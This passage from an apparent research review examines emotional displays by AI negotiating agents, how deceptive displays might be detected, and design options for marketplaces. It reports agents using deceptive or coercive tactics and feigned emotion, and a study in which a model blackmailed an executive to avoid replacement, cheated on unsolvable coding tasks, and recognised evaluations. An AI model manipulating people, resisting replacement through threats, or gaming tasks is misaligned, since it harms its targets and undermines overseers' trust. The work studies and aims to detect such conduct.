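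The benefit of EmoMAS was often small. When GPT-4o-mini collected debts, the average outcome was 14.8 percent with EmoMAS and 14.5 percent with no emotion policy, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EmoMAS seemed to help more against hostile opponents. When patients in the surgery domain applied pressure with deadlines and claims of scarcity, the agent reached agreement in 50 percent of talks with EmoMAS, compared with 20 percent without an emotion policy.

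Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge how often agents used deceptive or coercive tactics in the rescue domain, where opponents again applied pressure. For GPT-4o-mini, the manipulation rate was 61.5 percent when emotions were chosen from the payoff table alone, 56.3 percent with the component that learned from rewards, and 42.4 percent with the component that selected for plausibility. The full system's rate was 51.4 percent. Choosing emotions for their payoff may therefore encourage manipulation. But the comparison did not include an agent with no emotion policy, so it is impossible to tell whether emotional tactics raised the rate at all.

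### Assigned emotions in *Deal Me Maybe*

Luca and colleagues assigned emotions to their agents instead of training the agents to choose them. The buyer and seller each had one of six conditions (anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or no emotion), and the researchers tested all 36 pairs. Five models negotiated over 350 products, with the same model on both sides. The table gives the results by the buyer's emotion. Discounts are relative to the retail price and cover only completed deals.

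| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended in rejection | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87.19% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 54.91% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59.12% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 55.73% | 8.0% |
| None | 15.33% | 56.94% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30.27% | 10.1% |

The deal rates look low partly because half the negotiations allowed no valid deal, since the buyer's budget was only 80 percent of the seller's cost. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20 percent above the retail price, enough to pay the full asking price from the start. Angry buyers turned down nearly all of those deals too.

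Fearful buyers saved less on average than happy ones, about 0.6 percent of the retail price per negotiation compared with about 2.9 percent, if a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero. They got bigger discounts when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals.

The discounts for fearful buyers also rest on very few deals. DeepSeek-R1's fearful buyers got the largest discount, 23.7 percent, but closed only 0.11 percent of their talks, about 14 deals out of 12,600. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, sellers broke their instructions by selling to fearful buyers below cost, by 4.1 percent on average. Some of the apparent bargaining power of fear therefore came from the sellers' mistakes.

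### Showing an emotion and acting on it

All of these systems put the emotion into the sender's prompt. The prompt changes the message the target reads, but it can also change what the sender offers, how long it keeps negotiating and whether it accepts. If an angry buyer gets a lower price, the seller may have responded to the anger, or the buyer may have made lower offers and refused more often. In the experiments on how people react to anger, by contrast, a script usually fixed the sender's offers so that only the emotion varied.

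The angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* are the clearest example of an emotion changing the behavior of the agent that expresses it, since they refused prices they could afford. Even when given the emotion label without bargaining instructions, they closed at most 1.66 percent of their talks with any type of seller.

Sellers with different emotions also charged different prices, as the next table shows, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of emotion on the buyer's final decision.

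| Seller's emotion | Average discount in completed deals | Ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Happiness | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Fear | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Sadness | 13.1% | 11.4% |
| None | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Surprise | 17.5% | 18.0% |

The deal rate rises almost in step with the discount. Buyers may therefore have accepted offers from surprised sellers because those offers were cheaper, without responding directly to the surprise. The discounts come only from talks that succeeded, so they do not prove this explanation.

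Luca and colleagues also found that sellers cut their prices about twice as much per round for angry buyers as for buyers with no emotion, which looks more like an effect on the target. However, talks with angry buyers averaged 6.1 rounds, compared with 10.6 for buyers with no emotion. Multiplying the average cut per round by the number of rounds gives a rough total that is only about 15 percent larger for angry buyers. The larger cuts per round may arise because sellers make most of their concessions early whatever the buyer's mood, and angry buyers leave before later rounds lower the average.

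The same problem affects the other systems. EvoEmo's emotion prompt goes to the model that sets the buyer's offers, and EmoDistill trains the wording of messages that contain the agent's offers. Before training, EmoDistill tested each of the 28 emotions separately, and several changed the agent's score. A judge scored the agent's own messages on features such as concrete proposals and firm opening demands, so the test measured the sender by design.

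A direct effect on the target is still plausible. In *EvoEmo*, Long and colleagues argue that an emotional message should influence the model that reads it, because language models learn from human text, in which anger and sadness accompany particular responses. But by the same argument, an emotional prompt should also influence the model that writes the message. The differences between GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek sellers do not establish a direct effect, because the two models may respond differently to low offers as well as to emotions.

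Which explanation is right matters a great deal for deception, though it may not matter to a principal who only wants a lower price. The angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* rejected the deal in 87 percent of their negotiations, so a seller who took their anger as a sign that they would walk away was usually correct. Their displays of anger were mostly sincere, but one cannot tell them from bluffs by an average deal rate.

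### An experiment that would separate the two effects

An experimenter could split the sender into two programs. One decides what to offer and whether to accept or leave. The other turns each decision into a message with an assigned emotion, without changing the price or adding facts. The ban on new facts matters because a claim about a budget, such as "this is all I have left," might work just as well in a flat tone.

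The experimenter would then vary the emotion in each program independently. The table shows invented results for the average amount a seller concedes to a buyer.

| | Calm message | Angry message |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm decisions** | $10 | $12 |
| **Angry decisions** | $18 | $21 |

In this example, the angry message gains the buyer only $2 or $3 of the $11 difference between $10 and $21, and harder bargaining accounts for the rest. A study that used an ordinary emotion prompt would report that anger gained the buyer the full $11, because such a prompt changes both the message and how hard the buyer bargains.

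Final prices are an imprecise measure because a small change early on can change the rest of the conversation. It would be better to stop a negotiation at a chosen point, write a calm and an angry version of the same offer, and collect perhaps 100 replies to each from the seller's model. Everything before the message is identical, so any consistent difference in the seller's next price comes from the message. A third version that is firm but unemotional would help separate the effect of anger from that of assertiveness.

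The same design could test for deception if the experimenter also varied the buyer's real limit. A separate copy of the seller's model could estimate that limit after reading each version, so that asking for the estimate did not affect the negotiation. Suppose the angry message makes the seller think the buyer can pay less, although the real limit has not changed, and the seller lowers its price as a result. If the seller would have kept its price had it seen the real limit, the message misled it about something that changed its decision.

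Anyone running this experiment now would also need newer models. *Deal Me Maybe* used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and EvoEmo used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. None of these is current in October 2026. EmoMAS used GPT-4o-mini and small Qwen models, and EmoDistill trained Qwen2.5-7B, although the Qwen3.5-Plus model that generated its practice negotiations is more recent. Newer models may resist emotional pressure better or apply it more skilfully, and it is impossible to tell which from the published deal rates and savings.

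## Identifying deceptive displays

A bluffing agent and a sincere one can send the same angry message, so the message alone is usually not enough to tell whether the anger is deceptive. An ordinary buyer can only look for flaws in the display or compare it with what the agent does later. Someone with access to the underlying system can also run controlled tests on copies of the agent or examine what happens inside it.

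### Signs in the face

The psychologist Paul Ekman described four signs that can give away a false facial expression: the real emotion appears for a fraction of a second, it shows through a smile meant to cover it, the expression lasts too long, or the expression is stronger on one side of the face. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Rehm and André (2005) gave a virtual character lopsided expressions and smiles that imperfectly masked another emotion, and tested whether people noticed.

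In the first experiment, 29 students watched two versions of the character praise ten films. One version smiled normally, while the other's smile contained traces of a negative emotion, such as the raised upper lip and lowered brows of disgust. Fourteen percent of the students found the version with the flawed smile more trustworthy, 32 percent chose the other, and the rest saw no difference. On credibility, 14 percent chose the flawed smile and 43 percent chose the normal one. These differences were significant only at the 10 percent level. The students could not explain what had bothered them about the flawed smile, and they rated the quality of the two animations about equally.

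The second experiment was a dice game in which players roll in secret and must announce a higher score than the previous player, truthfully or not. The next player either believes the announcement or challenges it. Twenty-four students played in pairs against the character, and anyone who beat it won €5. They knew that it might not hide its emotions perfectly. The students caught 72 percent of its lies when its face showed the signs and 73 percent when it did not. The rate of false accusations was 54 percent in both conditions.

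That does not show that the signs were useless, because the character told only 22 lies with them and 19 without. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two catch rates has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. When the announced score was neither very likely nor very unlikely, players caught 70 percent of lies with the signs and 53 percent without, though this difference was not significant either. Players could also judge whether the character was lying by working out the odds of a roll, and they took hesitations in its recorded human voice as evidence of lying, whether or not its face showed the signs.

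People are also poor at detecting deception in human faces. Rehm and André cite work by Ekman and colleagues in which observers generally did no better than chance at telling honest faces from deceptive ones. The few who did better said they had used facial signs.

Software might detect signs of insincerity more reliably than people do, but a virtual face need not show any. A flawless smile is therefore no evidence of sincerity, and a strange one may result from poor animation. As a result, people could suspect an honest agent with a badly drawn face more than a deceptive agent with a well-drawn one.

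The accuracy of automatic emotion classifiers also depends heavily on the faces they were trained on. In *Wrong Face, Wrong Move*, Freire-Obregón (2025) trained three classifiers on different collections of posed photographs and tested them all on one of those collections, which contained mostly European faces. The classifier trained on that collection was right 96 percent of the time. The one trained on mostly North American faces was right 37 percent of the time, and the one trained on photographs of ten Japanese women was right 19 percent of the time. Random guessing among the seven emotions would be right about 14 percent of the time.

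Freire-Obregón attributes the gap partly to cultural and demographic differences, but the collections also differ in size and image quality, and the Japanese one has only 213 pictures. The experiment shows that face-reading software can fail badly outside its training data, but not how much culture matters or how well people from one culture read faces from another. If the software mistakes an agent's regret for amusement, it will wrongly report a mismatch between the agent's expression and its conduct.

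### Labelling words and actions

A text classifier is a program that labels messages, for example as "appeals to guilt" or "invents a deadline". It can be a language model given written definitions of the labels, like the GPT-5 judge that counted manipulative tactics in the EmoMAS study.

Classifiers are better suited to detecting manipulation than deception. When a companion app begs a departing user to stay, a reader can recognise the pressure almost entirely from the wording. But when a seller says "your offer upsets me", whether the statement is deceptive depends on the lowest price the seller would accept. If bluffing and sincere sellers are equally common and write the same message, a classifier that reads only the message cannot do better than chance at telling them apart.

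Even a good classifier's flags are often wrong when manipulation is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In the five companion apps where De Freitas and colleagues judged 37 percent of farewell replies manipulative, about 84 percent of its flags would be correct. In an app where only 1 percent of replies are manipulative, about 8 percent of its flags would be correct.

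Vague language also makes deception hard to identify. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analyzes 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us* played by agents running on Llama 3.2. In this game, a few "impostors" secretly kill the other players, then deny it in meetings where everyone votes on whom to eject. The paper classifies the agents' statements by purpose, with one category for expressions of a state of mind, such as an apology for not noticing a body. It also classifies the deception, which consisted mostly of hedged or ambiguous statements. Outright falsehoods were rare, so fact-checking would have exposed little of the deception.

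In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the same game with different agents and found nearly the opposite. In 192 games, about 92 percent of the verbal deceptive acts were false claims, and only about 1 percent were equivocation. They built a three-dimensional version of the game in Minecraft, where agents that process images and text can follow, attack and avoid each other as well as talk. They defined 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 physical and 12 verbal. The physical ones include pretending to work on a task, checking for witnesses before a kill, and walking past a body without reporting it.

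The models and prompts differed, but the definitions probably matter too. Ahn and colleagues count an impostor's accusation of an innocent player as a falsehood, even if it is only a hint that someone has been quiet. A classifier built on either scheme would reflect such choices.

Two of the researchers developed the 23 categories by labelling 48 games separately and then reconciling their lists. An outside student who had not seen the list labelled five games and came up with 16 categories. These matched eight of the 23 exactly and another 11 partly or within a broader category, so the scheme does not reflect only the team's own judgment.

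Ahn and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, could do the labelling. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

| Games played by | Two people | Person and language model |
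|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.827 | 0.623 |

The model's agreement is good for such a subjective task, although the second row is based on only two games. But these figures do not measure how well it detects deception. It was given the impostors' names and instructed to label only them, so it could not accuse an honest player. It also read the agents' private notes. In one, an impostor planned to avoid suspicion by faking a task, which another player would have seen only as someone standing at a control panel.

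The scheme covers non-verbal deception rather than emotion. The nearest category to an emotional display is a plea for trust, such as "honestly" or "trust me", which the model found 19 times in the 192 games. Ahn and colleagues caution that some labelled acts may simply be good play. Adapting the method to emotional displays would require a log of the event, the display, the agent's private limit and its next move, because the label "feigned regret" depends on all four.

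### Comparing displays with later conduct

A target without access to private notes can still keep a record. The Bayesian observer of Terada and colleagues estimates a partner's social value orientation θ but takes every display at face value. A more careful observer would also estimate a second quantity, *F*, which is whether the partner fakes its displays:

*p*(θ, *F* | history) ∝ *p*(θ, *F*) × ∏ₜ *P*(decisionₜ | θ, *F*, emotionₜ₋₁) × *P*(emotionₜ | θ, *F*, outcomeₜ)

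The product runs over all rounds *t*. A partner that does not fake still shows regret depending on θ, while a faker shows it after every exploitation, whatever its θ. The decision term now includes the previous display, because sincere regret should make another defection less likely.

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a partner defects with probability 0.2 after sincere regret and 0.7 after feigned regret. Each defection after a display of regret is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 times as likely from a faker, so two defections favour faking by 3.5² = 12.25, or about 12 to 1. The observer's conclusion also depends on their initial estimate. Someone who thought faking had a 50 percent chance should now put it at 92 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should put it at 58 percent.

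The next table separates selfish partners that fake regret from those that do not. It is based on the earlier assumption that half of all partners are selfish and half of those fake regret, and on the assumption that the player keeps cooperating.

| What the player sees | Prosocial | Selfish, does not fake | Selfish, fakes regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An exploitation, then regret | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
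| A second exploitation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Regret again | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| A third exploitation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Each time the partner exploits the player, it becomes less likely that the partner is prosocial. Its displays of regret are mainly evidence against it being a selfish partner that does not fake emotion, since that type rarely shows regret. By the end, the player has good reason to distrust both the partner and its emotional expressions.

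An observer who accuses too quickly will wrongly accuse some sincere partners who defected by mistake or because their circumstances changed. Waiting reduces that risk, as the following table shows for the same probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7.

| Displays of regret observed | Accuse if the partner then defected at least | Sincere partners accused | Fakers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 4% | 49% |
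| 5 | 3 times | 6% | 84% |
| 10 | 5 times | 3% | 95% |

The player is exploited while collecting this evidence. A clever faker can also make the evidence scarce by behaving well for a while after each apology. After exploiting its opponent, De Melo and Terada's extortion strategy defects again only 46.2 percent of the time. An observer who knew that figure would need about 14 displays on average to reach odds of 12 to 1, compared with about four for the faker in the example. But the strategy exploits even an opponent who always cooperates in only about 36 percent of rounds, or roughly seven times in a 20-round game.

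People seem to check an agent's emotional displays against its conduct informally, since they prefer agents whose displays and conduct match. This check works for regret because the agent's conduct in the next round shows whether it does what the regret implied. But a buyer may never be able to test a seller's claim about the lowest price it will accept, because the buyer either pays or leaves.

### Controlled tests

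An auditor who can run copies of an agent can test for deception without waiting for the agent's conduct to reveal it. The auditor can set the agent's private limit, keep the conversation the same and change only the audience. Sincere distress should depend on the limit, while distress displayed only to extract money should depend on whether the buyer is likely to give in.

Suppose the auditor has a buyer offer $80 to each of two selling agents. In some runs, the transcript shows that the buyer raised an earlier offer when the agent complained. In others, it shows that the buyer ignored the complaint. The table gives invented results for how often each agent expresses distress at the $80 offer.

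| Seller's limit | Buyer's response to the earlier complaint | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Ignored it | 5% | 10% |
| $60 | Raised the offer | 5% | 80% |
| $85 | Ignored it | 85% | 15% |
| $85 | Raised the offer | 85% | 85% |

Raising the limit makes agent A 80 percentage points more likely to show distress, and changing the buyer makes no difference. For agent B, raising the limit adds 5 points and a susceptible buyer adds 70. With 100 runs for each combination, chance alone would rarely move a difference by more than about 14 points, so these patterns would be easy to tell apart.

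The auditor can also apply Ward and colleagues' intent test by giving agent B the same reward at any price and checking whether it stops expressing distress.

Adapting to an audience is not necessarily deceptive. Agent B's distress is accurate when its limit is $85, and a considerate agent might also soften an honest complaint for a buyer who dislikes complaints. The 80 percent in the second row is strong evidence of deception because the agent would have accepted the offer. The auditor has tested only why the agent produces the display. Testing whether buyers believe it requires a separate experiment, such as the one with calm and angry versions of the same offer.

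An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised evaluations so readily that it never blackmailed anyone in that scenario.

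The auditor also has to test the agent as its principal will run it. When Ahn and colleagues changed only how the innocent players remembered events and planned, the win rate of impostors running on GPT-4.1-mini fell from 60 to 25 percent. An agent's emotional tactics could be just as sensitive to a new prompt or a different opponent.

### Evidence from inside a language model

With access to a model's internal workings, researchers can look for a state that conflicts with the display. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for representations of emotion in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They did this in four steps:

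1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who experiences that emotion.
2. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions, leaving a pattern specific to each one, which they call an emotion vector.
4. They removed components that also vary in emotionally neutral text.

The researchers then tested whether these vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activations, a technique called steering. In the blackmail scenario, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs without steering, 72 percent when they strengthened "desperate", and none when they strengthened "calm". In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, it cheated about 5 percent of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 percent when they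 strongly amplified it.

The cheating result is more relevant to detecting deception, because steering towards desperation increased cheating without leaving clear signs of emotion in the text. An unsteered model's "desperate" vector was also highly active during its reasoning before it drafted a blackmail email, but the email was polite and professional, so someone who read only the email would not have known about the activity.

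An active emotion vector does not show that the model feels anything. The same vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters and of the user, and they mostly track the emotion relevant to the next words. The "angry" vector would therefore probably be active when an agent writes an angry message, whether or not the offer was bad, just as a novelist has to think about anger to write a furious character. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model has feelings. They call the patterns "functional emotions" because the patterns influence its behaviour roughly as emotions influence people.

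Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even that goes too far. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that the model detects emotionally significant situations, but see no comparable reorganisation of its processing. They also point out that human emotions do not have consistent signatures in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

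Their second point is the stronger one for detection, because a model would need a concept of fear to fake fear. Their claim that nothing reorganises the model's processing is less secure, because Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured the model's output, and those results cannot rule out changes in attention. Either way, the dispute is about what to call these states, and neither paper offers evidence that the model feels anything.

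An active emotion vector is also not evidence that a model intends to deceive. Steering shows that an emotion representation can cause blackmail or cheating, but not that the model produces a particular display to mislead someone. A selling agent's "desperate" vector might be active because the offer is below the agent's minimum, or because the agent is writing a plea that it expects to work.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to detect a character's hidden emotions. They trained a classifier on the model's activations during dialogues involving 15 emotions. It identified the hidden emotion 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. But when they applied it to a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They also found a separate representation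 of "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. This representation may be more useful for detecting masking.

For bargaining, it would be better to look for the true fact that the display misrepresents. If a probe could detect from the agent's activations that it regards $80 as acceptable, an auditor could compare that with its complaint. Ahn and colleagues report that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso detected deception from activations in text-only *Among Us* in 2025. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers of activations, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into potentially interpretable features. Such a detector might respond to the role of impostor in general rather than to a particular lie. An auditor could check this by varying an agent's limit, as in the controlled tests, and seeing whether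 the signal changes with it.

### The cost of a false accusation

How much evidence a target needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a buyer has offered $80 for a camera, the agent has replied that the offer upsets it, and the buyer must either raise the offer to $90 or stand firm. If the agent's limit is $60, standing firm saves $10. If its limit is $85, standing firm loses the sale. When the camera is worth *v* dollars to the buyer and *p* is the probability that the agent is bluffing, standing firm is better if:

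10*p* > (*v* − 90)(1 − *p*), or *p* > (*v* − 90) ÷ (*v* − 80)

A buyer who values the camera at $100 should stand firm if a bluff is more likely than not, but one who values it at $120 should do so only if the probability of a bluff is above 75 percent. The buyers with the most to lose therefore need the strongest evidence, which makes them the easiest to bluff.

The formula leaves out the $5 profit an honest seller loses when a buyer wrongly treats it as bluffing. In a repeated game, a false accusation can also turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection, which harms both players for as long as it lasts. Honest partners would face more of these accusations as deceptive agents became more common, because widespread faking makes even sincere regret less convincing.

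## Designing expressive agents that act among people

A buyer who cannot tell an agent's bluff from an honest complaint depends on what the shop and the marketplace decide. The buyer is the agent's target. The shop is the agent's principal and decides what the agent may do to get a better price. The marketplace is the overseer, responsible for checking the agent's conduct, and it decides what to allow and what to check.

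Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people's roles help determine what they are accountable for and what they can observe. The buyer sees the agent's message but not its limit, while the shop knows the limit but may look only at the final price. An overseer could compare the message with the limit, but Mirsky and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval wear people down. A manager who had to approve 500 angry messages a day, for example, would probably stop reading them. Mirsky and colleagues also warn that referring a decision to someone who lacks the time, context or expertise achieves little.

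One person can also have two roles. A shop manager who checks the agent's messages profits from the ones that work. A subscriber to a companion app may feel like its principal, but when the companion begs them to stay, it is acting for the company.

### What principals want their agents to do

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked people to rate whether they would let an agent use each of 17 tactics for them, from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The table gives average ratings from three studies.

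| Type of tactic | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with an extreme demand | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Withholding information | Hiding the principal's real limit | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion | Seeming to care about the opponent's welfare | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating the principal's alternatives | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
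| Negative emotion | Showing anger to extract concessions | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

People were about as reluctant to authorise strategic anger and disappointment as outright lies, but they readily accepted strategic warmth. Mell and colleagues count misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion as deception but treat positive emotion as a way to build rapport. This is too generous to positive emotion, since an agent that pretends to care about a buyer's welfare can mislead the buyer as badly as one that pretends to be angry.

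In the first study, 741 people recruited online imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house, either themselves or by programming an agent. Those programming an agent endorsed deception more, at 4.17 compared with 3.86, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This goes against earlier work in which people programmed agents to be fairer than they were themselves. Among people who imagined negotiating themselves, those with more negotiating experience endorsed deception more, but experience made no clear difference among those who imagined programming an agent.

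Mell and colleagues suspected that bad experiences explained the link between negotiating experience and deception, so they asked 173 people how pleasant their past negotiations had been. But experienced negotiators reported more pleasant negotiations, and pleasantness on its own was unrelated to deception. Less pleasant negotiations went with more deception only among people with similar amounts of experience. The difference between programming an agent and negotiating directly was in the same direction as before, but it was not significant in this smaller sample.

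The third study created the experience instead of asking about it. First, 190 people rated the tactics as instructions for their own agent. They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another participant, and rated the tactics again. The agent was either polite or rude, and either fair or tough, meaning that it demanded nearly everything at first and conceded slowly. None of the agents lied or withheld information. *Welcome to the Real World*, an earlier paper by Mell, Lucas and Gratch that appears to describe the same experiment, gives separate results for negative emotion and misrepresentation.

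| Tactics | Before tough agent | After tough agent | Before fair agent | After fair agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

Ratings on all three measures changed differently depending on whether people had met a tough or a fair agent, but the agent's politeness made no reliable difference. For deceptive tactics as a whole, ratings fell significantly after a fair agent, while the rise after a tough one was not significant. The fair-agent group happened to start with higher ratings and finished with lower ones, so some of the change may be a drift back towards the average. After the negotiation, the tough-agent group rated negative emotion 0.49 points higher than the fair-agent group, with a standard error of about 0.26 by a rough calculation.

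There is moderate evidence that one hard negotiation makes people more willing to let their own agents fake anger. If the effect is real and lasts, it could spread through a market, because tough agents, even honest ones, would lead the people on the other side to authorise deception.

How a principal gives instructions may matter too. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which delegating a task to a machine made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred their agents to cheat covertly when the agents' design left the cheating implicit. A shop can set its agent to "maximise price" without explicitly instructing it to fake distress.

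People also lie to agents directly. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) told participants that their opponent was either a person or an AI system, and let them choose whether an avatar would show the opponent their facial expressions, captured by webcam. The opponent was actually a script, and the software transmitted no expressions. Among the 82 participants whose data the researchers kept, 39.3 percent of those who refused to share their expressions lied, compared with 16.7 percent of those who agreed. Those who refused also scored higher, with 25.5 points to 20.9.

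Jahan and Mell suggest that visual anonymity made deception easier. But the percentages correspond to 11 liars out of 28 and nine out of 54. Participants also chose whether to share, and someone who already planned to lie had a good reason to refuse. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that requiring people to show their faces would make them honest. Participants' beliefs about whether the opponent was human made no detectable difference to lying, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

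### How people judge deceptive machines

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) surveyed 424 people in the United States about deception at work. Each participant read five stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. The deceiver was human for some participants and a machine for others. In one story, a marketing machine profits from customers' mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

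Participants found deception by machines about as permissible as deception by people. The estimated difference was 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a margin of error of about 0.35, so a large difference is unlikely. Trust and willingness to buy the service did not differ detectably either. However, participants held the person or organisation that benefited about half a point less responsible when the deceiver was a machine. People and organisations may therefore escape a little of the blame by delegating deception to a machine.

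Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested a case much closer to an emotional display. In one story, a robot that cannot feel anything helps a shop worker carry a couch. It complains that it will be sore tomorrow, so she tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help. Each of the 498 participants read this story or one of two others, then rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to 100 (approve) and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

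| Story | Approval | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot complains of soreness it cannot feel | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Cleaning robot secretly films a guest | −74.6 | 78.3 |

Of those who read about the couch, 55 percent called the robot's behaviour deceptive and 22 percent said it was not. Danaher's view that a false appearance of feeling is best not thought of as deception therefore conflicts with how most of these people used the word. But the robot's complaint also left a colleague to do its share of the lifting, and participants may have objected to that. Participants approved of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's, which they rated as equally deceptive, and many justified it as a way to spare her pain, so approval seems to depend on whom the deception helps.

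All of these are opinions about imaginary events. A designer can use them to predict what will cause offence when people discover it, but not which displays change people's decisions.

### What a buyer gains from seeing displays

Any rule that limits emotional displays can also remove useful information. The earlier example of an angry refusal gives a rough idea of how much. The camera was worth $100 to the buyer, and the shop's limit was $60 with probability 0.7 and $80 with probability 0.3. Suppose a buyer always responds to an angry refusal by offering $80 and to a calm one by repeating an offer of $60. If *h* is the share of sellers with an $80 limit that show anger and *b* is the share of sellers with a $60 limit that do, the buyer's average gain in dollars is:

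0.3*h* × 20 + 0.7*b* × 20 + 0.7(1 − *b*) × 40 = 28 + 6*h* − 14*b*

A buyer who never sees the anger repeats the $60 offer and gains $28 on average. Seeing the anger therefore helps the buyer when 6*h* is more than 14*b*.

| $80-limit sellers that show anger | $60-limit sellers that show anger | Average gain if the buyer responds to anger |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $34.00 |
| 80% | 30% | $28.60 |
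| 100% | 100% | $20.00 |

This buyer gains $6 when displays are perfectly honest and loses $8 when bluffing is universal. At the rates in the original example, the gain is only 60 cents. A buyer who knew how common bluffing was could ignore anger whenever it was uninformative, so a restriction mainly protects buyers who trust anger too much.

### Removing the display, or tying it to something

The simplest option is to build agents without emotional displays. Such agents can't pressure people with a trembling voice or a plea, and many users would not miss the displays. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 106 papers, concludes that greater human likeness is not always better and that users often don't want agents for productive work to look human.

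A ban on emotional expression would do the most harm after an agent makes a mistake. Honest regret can restore trust, and it helped cooperation survive errors in simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents repair trust by explaining what went wrong and acknowledging the mistake. An agent can do that in plain words, such as "I misread your last move and will cooperate in the next round". But the main objection to a ban is that an agent without a face can still mislead people with a false explanation, since typed appraisals changed people's expectations about as much as facial expressions did.

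A less drastic option is to tie each display to a state that an auditor can check. The program that selects the emotion would receive the current offer, the agent's limit and its next planned move, but no prediction of how the target will react. The agent could express distress only at offers it will refuse, and regret only when it is bound to cooperate in the next round. Mirsky and colleagues describe architectures that connect displays to represented goals and beliefs in this way.

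Honest displays can work against an agent's principal. If a selling agent shows distress at every offer below $85 and calm at $85, a buyer can raise the offer a dollar at a time until the distress stops, and the shop gets only its minimum. An agent that must cooperate after showing regret can also be exploited, because in the game used earlier its opponent can then defect for 7 points instead of cooperating for 5. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a model in which adaptive agents became less cooperative towards machines they perceived as cooperative enough. A designer could limit the damage by having regret commit the agent to a single cooperative move rather than to unconditional cooperation.

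Mirsky and colleagues also warn that a display can match an agent's internal state and still be inappropriate or manipulative. For example, a shop could give its agent a target price of $150 for the camera, so that every realistic offer counted as a disappointment. The checkable state has to be one that matters to the person seeing the display, such as whether the agent will refuse the offer.

### Warning the target, or filtering the message

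A shop could tell buyers that its agent chooses emotional displays to get the shop a better price. This tells buyers more than saying that the agent is a machine, because a machine's displays may be sincere. The notice would work by leading buyers to treat the agent's complaints as weaker evidence of the lowest price the shop will accept.

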